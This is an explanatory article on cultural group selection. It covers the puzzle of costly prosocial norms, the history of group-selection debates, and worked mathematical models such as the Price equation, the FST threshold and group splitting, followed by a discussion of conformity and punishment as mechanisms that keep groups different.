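# Cultural Group Selection and the Spread of Costly Prosocial Norms

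## The puzzle of costly norms and the idea of selection between groups

Cultural group selection is a hypothesis about why people follow rules that cost them something and mostly benefit others. It holds that norms of fairness, honesty and sacrifice spread because groups that hold and enforce them grow, survive, attract members or find imitators more often than groups without them. Anthropologists, biologists and economists have argued since the 1980s about the evidence for the hypothesis and about what exactly it claims.

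People pay taxes, vote in elections that their one ballot will not decide, and fight in wars. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, gathered experimental evidence that many people cooperate in anonymous games that they will play only once, and that players who can contribute to a common pot usually begin by putting in substantial sums. They also pointed to travellers, who can walk around a poor foreign city carrying what is locally a small fortune with little risk of robbery. But some people never cooperate, and when a game runs for many rounds, the first defections provoke others and contributions fall towards zero unless the players can punish each other.

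Biologists have two standard explanations for helping, kinship and reciprocity, and neither accounts well for costly prosocial norms. Under kinship, a gene for helping can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of the two parties, exceeds the cost to the helper. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, but it is close to zero for strangers, so no ordinary benefit is large enough. Reciprocity requires the two parties to meet again. Neither condition holds in passing encounters between unrelated strangers, and Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, call cooperation in such encounters a fundamental puzzle. Reputation may fill part of the gap, since a person who helps a stranger can earn the help of onlookers. But Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity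 undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, found in their models that a good reputation in a small group can work against cooperation in the larger group around it.

### Norms, free-riders and two kinds of success

A norm is a learned standard of behaviour that a group shares, and people who break it face disapproval or punishment. A costly prosocial norm requires people to give something up for the benefit of others. The problem is free-riders, who benefit from other people's cooperation without contributing. A free-rider might, for example, enjoy public order but dodge both taxes and military service.

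The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses a numerical example to show how free-riders outcompete helpers. Individuals meet in pairs. Two helpers get 11 units each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish one gets 20 and the helper gets nothing. A selfish individual therefore gets more than a helper would with either kind of partner (20 rather than 11 with a helper, 5 rather than 0 with a selfish partner). If half the population are helpers and pairs form at random, helpers average 5.5 units and selfish individuals 12.5. If the units are offspring, the share of helpers falls every generation until none remain. Yet a pair of helpers does more than twice as well as a selfish pair, and selection between groups can act on that difference.

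In the example, success means offspring. But norms can also spread through social learning, when people imitate others or are taught by them. Anything passed on this way is a cultural trait, such as a dialect, a recipe, or a rule about who shares meat with whom. A cultural trait succeeds when more people come to hold it, so a norm can spread even if it causes its holders to have fewer children. Similarly, when one firm's methods spread through an industry, the staff of the losing firms need not have smaller families, since they can find jobs elsewhere. In *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission*, Micheletti (2020) distinguishes selection on biological fitness from selection on cultural fitness, and warns that confusing them hinders attempts to combine biological and cultural explanations of behaviour.

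Traits also differ in how they spread. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of the fishing groups known as gangs, contrasts the radio antenna, which neighbouring gangs can see and copy, with a good bookkeeping system, which outsiders cannot see. The bookkeeping may still spread if gangs that never develop it tend to fail while the others expand.

### Darwin's tribes and the rejection of the 1960s

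In *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874), Charles Darwin reasoned that the bravest men in a tribe would die in larger numbers than the rest, and that a man who chose death over betraying his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". Survival of the fittest within the tribe could therefore hardly have made such men more common. But Darwin also argued that, although high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe, a tribe with many members ready to help one another and sacrifice themselves would defeat most other tribes, "and this would be natural selection".

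Darwin recognized that this does not explain how any tribe came to have many such members in the first place. He thought the circumstances were too complex to follow clearly, but he suggested some steps. People would learn that helping others usually brings help in return, which he called a low motive, and the habit of helping would strengthen their sympathy. Praise and blame would be a much stronger influence. A man who risked his life for glory would inspire others to seek it too, and his example might help his tribe more than fathering children who took after him.

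That last remark comes very close to the idea of cultural success, and present-day advocates of cultural group selection regard Darwin as their forerunner. The claim is only partly fair, because Darwin did not clearly distinguish what children inherit from what they learn, and he believed that habits kept up over many generations probably become hereditary.

The founders of mathematical population genetics, R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, accepted that selection between groups could work in principle but doubted that it mattered much. For decades after the rise of modern genetics, many ecologists and students of animal behaviour nevertheless assumed that evolution produces whatever is good for the group or the species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned this assumption into an explicit theory. He argued that animals regulate their own numbers through their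 behaviour, and that selection between groups must have produced this behaviour because it serves the group at the individual's expense.

John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, tested how far this was likely to be true. He imagined mice living in haystacks, where a single fertilised female founds each colony, which then breeds in isolation for a season. Some mice carry a genotype for restrained breeding, and in any colony that contains both types, the unrestrained mice displace them. The history-of-ecology blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012) quotes the conditions that Maynard Smith thought restraint would need, which few animal populations meet. Groups must stay reproductively isolated for a time. One or a few founders must start each group, since otherwise no group would ever consist only of restrained animals. And a group that has outgrown its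 food supply must not immediately move in on its restrained neighbours' supply.

Gregory Pollock objected in 1989 that the model was biased against group selection, because a single cheat always converted its whole group, so selection would have had to destroy groups as fast as cheats arose in them. The blog post defends Maynard Smith on the ground that he seems to have chosen assumptions he believed would favour group selection. They can both be right, because the way the model formed and separated groups favoured restraint, but what it allowed to happen inside them made restraint very hard to sustain.

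George C. Williams reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Richard Dawkins later called the central difficulty "subversion from within". Individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, so a selfish mutation can usually spread through a cooperative group before that group outcompetes another.

Migration also weakens selection between groups, which depends on differences between them, because migrants who have children in a new group carry genes across the boundary. According to Richerson and colleagues, genetic differences between groups larger than families are hard to maintain unless migration is very small or some powerful force keeps recreating them. Selection for selfishness within every group also makes the groups more alike. By the 1970s most biologists had dropped group selection in favour of kinship as the explanation for animal altruism, having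 concluded that group selection was weak rather than impossible. The idea returned in the 1990s as multilevel selection, which separates success within groups from success between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this newer version is mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most cases, if not all.

### The revival for culture

The argument from migration is about genes. A migrant's child inherits the parents' genes whatever the neighbours are like, but may well grow up speaking the neighbours' language and keeping their customs. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, contrasts genetic models, in which migration quickly breaks down the differences between groups, with real migrants, whose second and later generations commonly shift towards the values of the society they live in, sometimes a long way.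 If newcomers take on local norms, groups can exchange people and stay culturally different.

Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an environmental scientist, built the theory on this difference. Their first papers on cultural evolution appeared in 1976 and 1978. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, a history of the field, traces their debt to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had argued that selection acts on culture as well as genes. Campbell thought the two were in conflict. Boyd and Richerson thought it too early to say whether they were, and the same history quotes their plan to start from "the simplest possible mathematical models" of how culture and genes interact. Their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, included a model in which copying the majority keeps groups different enough for selection between them to favour self-sacrifice.

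### Three meanings of "costly"

Since 1985, the term "cultural group selection" has come to cover three accounts. They agree that competition between groups matters but disagree about what maintains a norm from day to day, so "costly" means something different in each.

In the blind-copying account, people take up the norm without checking whether it benefits them. Richerson and Boyd (2005) illustrate this with two groups that have some migration between them. Members of the religious group help one another, while members of the non-religious group help nobody. Newcomers to either group mostly adopt what the majority does. A minority in the religious group drops the faith, free-rides and does better for it, but conformity keeps this minority from taking over, and the religious group outcompetes its neighbour. Following the norm is a net loss for believers, who would be better off free-riding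 even after every reward and punishment is counted. Richerson and Boyd accepted that the norm is a mistake in terms of the believer's genetic fitness. Copying the majority benefits people in most matters but leaves them worse off in this one. Critics doubt that people copy so uncritically when their own interests are at stake.

The punishment account removes the net loss from following the norm. Suppose that a fisherman loses 2 units by sharing his catch, but his neighbours will inflict a loss of 5 on anyone who keeps the whole catch. Sharing then leaves him 3 units better off than not sharing, and no member gains by deviating alone. Boyd and Richerson have stressed that this works for any rule, including useless and destructive ones, provided that a person loses more by being punished than by complying. Different groups can therefore settle on different norms, each stable within its group,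 and competition between groups then favours the stable norms that serve a group best. This process is called equilibrium selection between groups.

Most recent theoretical work takes this second line, which changes what the hypothesis predicts about people. In *A Different Kind of Animal* (2017), Boyd wrote that the theory predicts that norms maintained by self-interest will on the whole be good for the group, but does not predict that people will be altruists. He still gave unreflective copying a role. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of the book, describes the particular weight he puts on blind imitation in explaining how innovations spread. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis disagree with him about altruism. They hold that punishing others is itself a sacrifice, in which case the altruist is the person who punishes rather than the person who shares.

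The competition-dependent account, developed by Peter Turchin and Paul Smaldino among others, is compatible with different views of the psychology involved. It concerns elaborate institutions (sets of rules, with monitoring and sanctions, that change how much people gain from cooperating) that would decline within every group if groups stopped competing, above all in war. In a town militia, for example, men who evade service do better than men who serve, even after fines and honours, so evasion keeps spreading within the town. The militia lasts because towns without one are conquered. The cost of serving is a loss relative to one's neighbours, which is not always a loss overall. A defender who holds his post does worse than a comrade who slips away, but he may do better than if he had also left, if his absence would have let the enemy in.

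These differences lead to different predictions. The blind-copying account can explain a gift to a stranger that nobody could ever discover. The punishment account has trouble explaining it, unless habits people form while others are watching carry over into private. If rivalry between groups ended, norms maintained by conformity or punishment should last, while the militia should decay. Some of the dispute over the hypothesis arises because critics refute the blind-copying account and defenders respond by defending the punishment account.

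### What has to be true

For the hypothesis to explain much about human societies, in any of these forms, four things must hold.

Cultural group selection requires culture to work as a system of inheritance, in which people learn ways of behaving from others and pass them on with reasonable fidelity. If everyone instead worked out how to behave from their own circumstances, groups would differ only where their surroundings differed, and selection would have nothing lasting to act on. As evidence that surroundings alone don't explain the differences between groups, Richerson and colleagues cite populations with the same environment and technology but quite different institutions.

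Groups also have to differ in the norms and institutions they pass on, but how much is disputed. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review of research on migration, says there must be more cultural variation between groups than within them. This is stricter than the theory needs, because the amount required depends on how much a norm costs its followers and how much it helps their group.

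The differences then have to affect which groups succeed. This is the hardest condition to establish from history, because winners and losers usually differ in climate, numbers and weapons as well as in norms. A paragraph after his lines about the victorious tribe, Darwin admitted that it is very difficult to judge why one tribe has succeeded and not another.

Finally, if the other three conditions hold, norms should generally appear to serve the group. Many norms that ruined the groups holding them would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, but norms that serve the group are only modest evidence for it, because people who bargain over rules for their own benefit may arrive at similar ones.

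The study of Maine lobstering uses a less demanding standard, under which a case counts as cultural group selection if groups differ in some cultural state and that state spreads between them at different rates. Such cases are probably common, but that does not settle how much of human cooperation the process accounts for. The answer depends on how often selection between groups is strong enough to outweigh the free-rider's advantage within them.

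## When a costly norm can spread: the arithmetic of selection within and between groups

George Price's equation puts selection within groups and selection between groups on the same scale. It applies to both genes and culture, and requires only a trait, a measure of success and a population divided into groups.

Let x be a person's behaviour, 1 for someone who cooperates and 0 for someone who does not. Let w be that person's payoff, meaning the number of children who inherit the behaviour or, for a cultural trait, the number of people who copy it. The capitals X and W stand for the averages of x and w in one group, and x̄ and w̄ for the averages over the whole population. If every copy is faithful, the share of cooperators changes from one generation to the next by Δx̄, where

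w̄ · Δx̄ = Cov(W, X) + E[Cov(w, x)]

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Cov(W, X) compares groups and is positive if groups with more cooperators have higher average payoffs. E[Cov(w, x)] is the average of the comparisons within groups and is negative if cooperators earn less than others in their group. Larger groups count for more in both terms. *Cultural group selection for group-enthusiast physicists*, an online introduction to the theory, likens the split to the analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing variation among its sources. If copying is not faithful, for example because learners tend to drop the parts of a norm they dislike, the equation needs another term.

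*Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* gives the example of hunters who refrain from shooting female animals. Such a hunter brings home less meat than a neighbour who shoots whatever he sees, so the effect of restraint within the group is negative. But the herd grows faster where more hunters hold back, so the effect between groups is positive.

The Price equation can mislead about causes. Suppose a habit benefits only the person who has it. Groups where many people have the habit will still have higher average payoffs, so Cov(W, X) will be positive even though nobody's payoff depends on their group. *Multi-level selection in biology* (2013) reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha often prefers a linear regression, which can separate the effect of a person's own behaviour from the effect of their group's.

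### How different the groups have to be

The simplest model of a costly norm keeps these two effects apart from the start:

w = baseline − c · x + b · X

Each cooperator loses c, after counting all rewards and punishments. Everyone in the group, cooperator or not, receives b multiplied by the group's share of cooperators, so b is what each member would receive if everyone cooperated.

Now put these payoffs into the Price equation. A group of cooperators averages b − c more than a group of free-riders, so the between-group term is b − c multiplied by the variance between groups. Inside a group everyone receives the same benefit, and cooperators differ from their neighbours only in paying c, so the within-group term is −c multiplied by the variance within groups. FST is the share of all variation that lies between groups. If V is the total variance,

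w̄ · Δx̄ = (b − c) · FST · V − c · (1 − FST) · V = (b · FST − c) · V

V is positive as long as the population contains both types. Cooperation therefore spreads when b · FST is greater than c, or

FST > c/b

Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, trace this threshold to a 1975 paper by W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who also worked out the rule for kinship. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath published it in a different form in 2009, which the science writer Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, explains term by term. In the present notation it reads

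(b − c)/c > (1 − FST)/FST

The left side is the group's gain from cooperation relative to the individual's loss, and the right side is the variation within groups relative to the variation between them. Adding 1 to each side gives b/c > 1/FST, which is the same condition as before.

The required benefit rises steeply as groups become more alike. At an FST of 0.2, cooperation must produce 5 units of benefit for every unit it costs. At 0.1 it must produce 10, and at 0.002 it must produce 500. This range is realistic, since Handley and Mathew measured cultural FST values from 0.002 to 0.215 among Kenyan herders. A norm with a modest benefit could spread by this route at the top of that range but not at the bottom.

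### A worked example

In this example, two groups have 100 people each, with 80% cooperators in group A and 20% in group B. The values are b = 5, c = 1 and a baseline of 1, and each person's payoff is the number of copies their behaviour leaves in the next generation.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
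| Payoff of each cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Payoff of each free-rider | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Free-riders in the next generation | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| New share of cooperators | 76.2% | 11.1% | 56.7% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group, yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 56.7%. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because group A, where most of the cooperators live, grows to 420 people while group B grows only to 180.

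The FST condition gives the same answer. Each group's share of cooperators differs from the overall share of 0.5 by 0.3, so the variance between groups is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The total variance is 0.25, so FST is 0.36, well above the threshold c/b of 0.2. In the Price equation, the between-group term is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 and the within-group term is −1 × 0.16 = −0.16. Their sum is 0.20, and dividing it by the average payoff of 3 gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points in the overall share of cooperators.

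### Why the gain does not last

If the two groups continue in the same way, the overall share of cooperators rises to 62.8% in the second generation and 63.6% in the third. It then falls to 59.6%, 53.2% and 45.4% over the next three generations, and continues towards zero. By the third generation, group B makes up only about 4% of the population and FST has dropped to 0.08. Group A's faster growth can therefore no longer offset the decline of cooperators within group A, which has continued throughout.

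Mixing the groups ends the gain even sooner. Suppose that after the first generation everyone joins a new group of 100 at random. The new groups differ only by chance, so FST falls to about 0.01. The share of cooperators then drops, on average, from 56.7% to 49.5% in one generation, slightly below where it began.

So one burst of competition between groups is not enough. Something has to keep making the groups different at least as fast as free-riding and mixing make them alike. In Maynard Smith's haystack model, this happened because each colony had a single founder. Conformity or punishment might do the same in human groups.

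### Weak and strong altruism

Chance alone produces some difference between groups, and in small groups this can be enough for cooperation to spread. When people form groups of N at random, FST is on average 1/N, so cooperation spreads if b/N > c. But b/N is also the share of the benefit that returns to the cooperator who produced it, so cooperation spreads in randomly formed groups only if it leaves the cooperator better off.

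With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator in a group of four gives up 1 and gets back 1.25, so she gains 0.25 by cooperating. A free-rider in her group gains more, because he receives the same 1.25 without giving up anything. The biologist David Sloan Wilson called this weak altruism. In a group of 100, the same cooperator gets back only 0.05 and loses 0.95 overall, which is strong altruism. Strong altruism can spread only if cooperators are grouped with other cooperators more often than they would be by chance.

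A town militiaman is a weak altruist if his absence would let the enemy in. A taxpayer in a country of millions is a strong altruist unless the state punishes evasion, because he gets back almost nothing of what he pays. Contributions to large groups are mostly strong altruism, since the contributor's share of the benefit, b/N, shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Many biologists who work with kin selection would not call weak altruism altruism, since the helper gains from helping. Those who work with multilevel selection do, because the helper gains less than the other members of the group. The two sides agree about what will spread, but a claim that selection between groups "can explain altruism" may mean much less than it appears to if the altruism is weak.

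### Groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006) modeled a population in which new groups form by splitting, and the splitting renews the differences between groups. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) described the model in detail and derived its main result another way in *Group selection and kin selection*.

The population consists of m groups, each with at most n members. A cooperator gives up c of its payoff to provide a benefit b, which the other members of its group divide among themselves. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability that increases with its payoff, and the offspring joins its parent's group. When a group exceeds n members, a random member usually dies. With a small probability q, the group instead splits in two, and a random group disappears to keep the number of groups at m.

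Free-riders therefore multiply faster than cooperators in any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often than groups of free-riders. Because splitting is rare, each group has time to become all cooperators or all free-riders before it splits. For cooperation to spread from a single cooperator in a population of free-riders, the cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group, even though free-riders multiply faster there. Groups of cooperators must then take over the population, helped by their faster growth and more frequent splitting.

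Traulsen and Nowak asked when a cooperator is more likely to manage both than a newcomer whose behaviour makes no difference to anyone. When differences in payoff are small, each contest shifts the odds in proportion to the gap in payoffs multiplied by the number of rivals. Inside the group there are n − 1 rivals, and the gap is c + b/(n − 1), because free-riders also collect a share of the cooperator's benefit, which the cooperator does not. Between groups there are m − 1 rivals and the gap is b − c. Cooperation therefore has better than neutral odds when

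(b − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1) + b

which rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). If there are many groups, the 2 hardly matters and the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + n/m

The table applies both versions to a population of 1,000.

| Groups | Required b/c, simple version (1 + n/m) | Required b/c, fuller version (1 + n/(m − 2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 groups of 50 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 11 | 13.5 |
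| 5 groups of 200 | 41 | 67.7 |
| 2 groups of 500 | 251 | no benefit is large enough |

Cooperation thus does very poorly in a population divided into a few large groups. Cooperators must spread against within-group selection for longer before they take over a large group, and they gain less from taking one over when there are few groups.

Migration makes it harder for cooperation to spread. If each newborn moves to another group with a small probability λ, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q. The new term λ/q is roughly the number of migrants a group sends out between one split and the next, so each extra migrant raises the required ratio by 1. With 100 groups of 10 and five migrants per group between splits, the benefit of cooperation must be more than 6.1 times its cost, compared with 1.1 times without migration. Migrants in this model keep their original behaviour, so a human migrant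 who adopts the new group's customs would not count towards the number of migrants.

The model also assumes that every group competes equally with every other, so a group that splits may displace any other group, however far away. According to *The cancellation effect at the group level*, the existing models of group selection all share this assumption. In practice a growing group is more likely to push out its neighbours. If a group of cooperators and its neighbours split off from the same parent group, the neighbours are probably cooperators too, and replacing them does little to spread cooperation.

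Crowding can have a similar effect inside groups. In the worked example, group A grew to 420 people. If each group's land could support only 100 people, whatever their payoffs, both groups would return to 100 and the overall share of cooperators would fall to 43.7%. Lehmann and colleagues point out that helping does well in the splitting model because competition is strictly between groups. When individuals compete with their neighbours for local places, the extra competition among relatives cancels at least part of the benefit of helping. In some models, where each generation dies before the next breeds, it cancels the whole benefit.

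### Is this kin selection under another name?

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a process distinct from kin selection. Lehmann and colleagues replied that the mechanism in Traulsen and Nowak's model was kin selection, because groups that split rarely and exchange few migrants consist of relatives. They derived the model's inequality using standard kin-selection methods. They then derived a condition of the same form from a second model with a different life cycle, in which all adults breed once and die.

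The two methods agree in the worked example. The multilevel calculation was 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. A kin selection calculation, with FST as the relatedness, gives 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8, and multiplying by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.20 again. Relatedness here measures how much more alike two members of a group are than two people chosen at random. Genetic similarity usually comes from shared ancestry, but cultural similarity may come from learning from the same people, so people with no recent common ancestor can be closely "related" in their norms.

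Researchers disagree about how far this translation goes. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in 2010 that it holds only under narrow conditions, while Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild argued in 2011 that it is completely general. The problem arises when the cost and benefit of an act depend on what other people are doing. A regression still estimates both, but the estimates change as the population changes, and critics doubt that they describe anything in particular. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* recommends using both methods. Its analysis followed groups when selection was strong and genes when selection was weak, because each was more convenient in that case.

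This dispute matters less for cultural group selection than its intensity suggests. In the additive model, where b and c are fixed, a result still holds if it is shown to be "really" kin selection, and calling it group selection does not make cooperation easier to evolve. Under either description, researchers have to measure how much the groups differ and the norm's costs and benefits.

### When a higher FST gets in the way

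The costs and benefits of following many norms depend on how many other people follow them. For example, pushing into a queue draws angry reactions where most people wait their turn, but none where everyone pushes. Beheim and Bell extended the FST analysis to such cases and found that greater differences between groups can hinder the spread of a trait that benefits the group.

Suppose traders settle their debts by either an old custom or a new one, and deal only with members of their own group. Two traders who both use the new custom gain 2 each, two who use the old one gain 1 each, and a mismatched pair gains nothing. If 80% of all traders use the new custom and every group has the same mix, so that FST is 0, its users average 1.6 and the rest average 0.2. The new custom rises to 97% in the next generation. If instead each group uses only one custom, so that FST is 1, the averages are 2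 and 1, and the new custom rises only to 89%. It spreads less in this case because users of the old custom deal only with each other and so avoid mismatches.

While the new custom is rare, separating its users from other traders has the opposite effect and helps it spread. If 30% of traders use it and the groups are evenly mixed, its users receive an average payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.7 for the others, and its share falls to 27%. If everyone in a group uses the same custom, the new custom's share rises to 46%.

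When people enforce a norm by punishment, each new follower is another person who may punish offenders. If that punishment hurts offenders more than the follower's cooperation helps them, offenders' payoffs fall as the norm spreads. A high FST then protects the norm early on and later protects the groups that still reject it. But if offenders gain more from other people's cooperation than they lose through punishment, Beheim and Bell's model gives the familiar result that a higher FST always strengthens selection for the better norm.

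Differences between groups can also do harm when a group needs its members to do different jobs. Beheim and Bell mention the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, whose boats need a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail, with a carpenter and a blacksmith on shore. If one village had only harpooners and the next had only carpenters, FST between them would be very high, but neither village would be able to catch whales.

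An FST of 0.1 alone therefore does not show how strongly selection favours a norm. That also depends on how payoffs change as the norm spreads and, outside the additive model, on how common the norm already is. Beheim and Bell treat FST as fixed at one moment and leave its change over time to future models.

### Conditional cooperators and useful free-riders

The people in the additive model either always cooperate or never do. Real people often cooperate if others do, which can make it much easier for selection between groups to spread cooperation. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* describes a simulation that began with equal numbers of 27 strategies, including conditional ones. Average contributions to the common good fell from 0.5 to below 0.1 in the first 20 generations, then recovered and settled at around 0.8. With only unconditional strategies, contributions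 stayed near zero unless selection among individuals was weak.

*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. In its model, strong altruism can spread when initially rare, at realistic group sizes and migration rates, if altruists keep giving only when enough others give. In a repeated game, such altruists lose little in groups with few cooperators and get the full benefit in groups with many. The average cost of the norm is therefore much lower than the cost of a single act would suggest.

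But dividing people into groups does not always help conditional cooperators. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, modelled people who play a repeated game with every member of their group. Players mostly imitate successful members of their own group and occasionally imitate successful outsiders. Groups never die out, so strategies spread between them only by copying, as many cultural traits do. Populations divided into groups cooperated more than undivided ones when the benefit of cooperation was small, but less when it was large. In a small group, a player can get ahead by making sure that nobody else does better, and such strategies keep cooperation from starting. In a large population, lowering one rival's payoff hardly improves a player's standing, so more generous strategies can win.

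Even selection between groups may not favour full cooperation. Some tasks need only a certain number of contributors, and further help adds little. For such tasks, the model in *Beneficial laggards* often settles on a stable mixture of cooperators and free-riders, because groups with the right number of contributors do better than groups in which everyone contributes.

In a model by Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), described in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, free-riders help cooperation persist. The number of groups can rise and fall, whereas Traulsen and Nowak kept it constant. Free-riders breed faster than cooperators, so they fill groups sooner, and a full group splits. At most one group dies at each step, so the risk to each group falls as the number of groups grows. Groups with more cooperators are less likely to die than other groups.

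Under these rules, a population made up only of cooperators can die out because its groups grow too slowly to split before they perish. Making the cooperative trait more protective does not save the population, because the trait only shifts deaths from one group to another and has no effect when all groups are equally cooperative. Free-riders help because they breed faster and increase the number of groups, which lowers the risk for everyone, including cooperators. The effect disappears if cooperation protects a group regardless of how cooperative the other groups are.

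Babajanyan and colleagues had bacteria and tumours in mind, and reproduced the effect in a simulated bacterial film where only the cells at the edge are exposed to danger. A human parallel would need similar safety in numbers, such as a frontier where raiders can destroy only one settlement a year, however many there are. Free-riders would offer no such protection if each new settlement brought a new danger of its own.

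## What keeps groups different from one another: copying, punishment and institutions

Several mechanisms could keep cultural groups different despite migration and free-riding. They differ in how much they require of human psychology and in how well the evidence supports them.

### Copying the majority

Conformist learning means adopting the majority's behaviour with a probability higher than the majority's share of the population. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, give the example of a learner who observes four people, three of whom behave the same way. A learner who copied one of the four at random would adopt the common behaviour three times out of four, while a conformist would adopt it more often.

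In the standard model, from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, each learner observes three random members of the group. If two of them follow a norm, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3, and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. The number D measures the strength of the bias, from 0 for no bias to 1 for a learner who always sides with the majority. If p is the share of the group that follows the norm, the share after one round of learning is

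p′ = p + D · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when more than half the group follows the norm and negative when fewer do, so whichever behavior is already more common spreads.

Suppose that 90% of one group and 10% of another follow a norm, and that 5% of each group moves to the other every generation. Without conformity, the gap between the groups narrows by a tenth each generation. After seven generations it has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 38, and FST has fallen from 0.64 to 0.15. With conformity at D = 0.5, migration lowers the first group's share from 90% to 86%, but learning then raises it back to just over 90%. The groups settle at about 91% and 9%. But at this value of D, the difference disappears if more than 10% of each group moves every generation.

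Conformity must also overcome the attraction of free-riding. Suppose that people tend to copy those who are better off, and that followers of the norm are worse off than free-riders even after all rewards and punishments. If this copying lowers the followers' share by s · p(1 − p) each round, the norm spreads only in groups where D(2p − 1) is greater than s. With D = 0.5 and s = 0.2, more than 70% of the group must already follow it. A group at 80% rises to 81.6%, while a group at 60% falls to 57.6%. If s is greater than D, no group can keep the norm.

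So conformity can preserve self-sacrifice where it is already common, but works against it elsewhere. *Why humans might help strangers* cites analytical models in which conformist learning makes it harder for helping to evolve, and others in which learners who do not conform displace those who do.

Experiments on cooperation have found only weak signs of conformism. Shakti Lamba (2014) ran games in 14 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India who forage and grow crops. Players chose how much to contribute to a common pot, and they showed no clear tendency to follow the majority or to copy high earners. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2017) gave players in similar games various kinds of information about other players. The information never raised contributions and usually lowered them, because players preferred to copy the most successful people, who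 contributed less.

These results are strong evidence against the blind-copying account, in which conformity alone sustains a real sacrifice, but weaker evidence against conformity in general. People in a laboratory game can often see who earned what, whereas in ordinary life they may need years to find out whether honesty benefits them. Experiments suggest that people copy the majority more when they have no useful information about payoffs.

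### Punishment can hold almost any norm in place

Punishment can work without conformity. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson modelled people who interact repeatedly in a group and can harm one another at some loss to themselves. One strategy, which they called moralistic, is to obey a rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Where nearly everyone behaves this way, anyone who breaks the rule or fails to punish a violator loses more than he saves. People lose little by maintaining the threat because they seldom have to carry it out.

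Real sanctions can be severe. Handley and Mathew describe how Turkana herders in Kenya beat and fine age mates who show cowardice in a raid. The benefit to the group, b in the additive model, does not affect whether a rule is stable. Heavy punishment can therefore preserve a rule that families must ruin themselves to pay for funerals as easily as a rule that fishermen must share their catch.

Selection between groups therefore no longer has to offset cooperators' losses within every group. But a group can be stuck with a bad rule, because nobody gains by being the only one to break it. Selection between groups is still needed to spread better rules, a process called equilibrium selection. Even slow competition may be enough for that, provided the groups stay different for long enough.

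Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways the first group might acquire a good rule. Chance may move a group from one stable norm to another, most easily when the group is small. People may also adopt cooperative habits while copying useful skills. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where low-status fishermen have formed a cooperative. When the weather shifts and fish become the main source of protein, other villagers begin to copy both the fishermen's skills and their cooperative habits. Finally, a shared experience may change many minds at once. Their example is Japan, where defeat in the Second World War seems to have replaced a militaristic morality with a more pacifist one. They add that victory at Midway might have had the opposite effect. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how often groups change in these ways.

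Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) showed how differently people use the same power to punish. They ran the same experiment in 16 cities, mostly with students. Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In one version, players could also spend a token to deduct three from another member.

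In cities such as Boston and Zurich, players mostly punished people who had contributed less than themselves. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, they often punished people who had contributed at least as much, perhaps partly in revenge for earlier punishment. Average contributions in the version with punishment ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

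The experiment therefore supports the claim that punishment does not automatically produce cooperation. It does not show how these cities came to differ, and competition between groups is only one possible explanation.

### Who pays for the punishing

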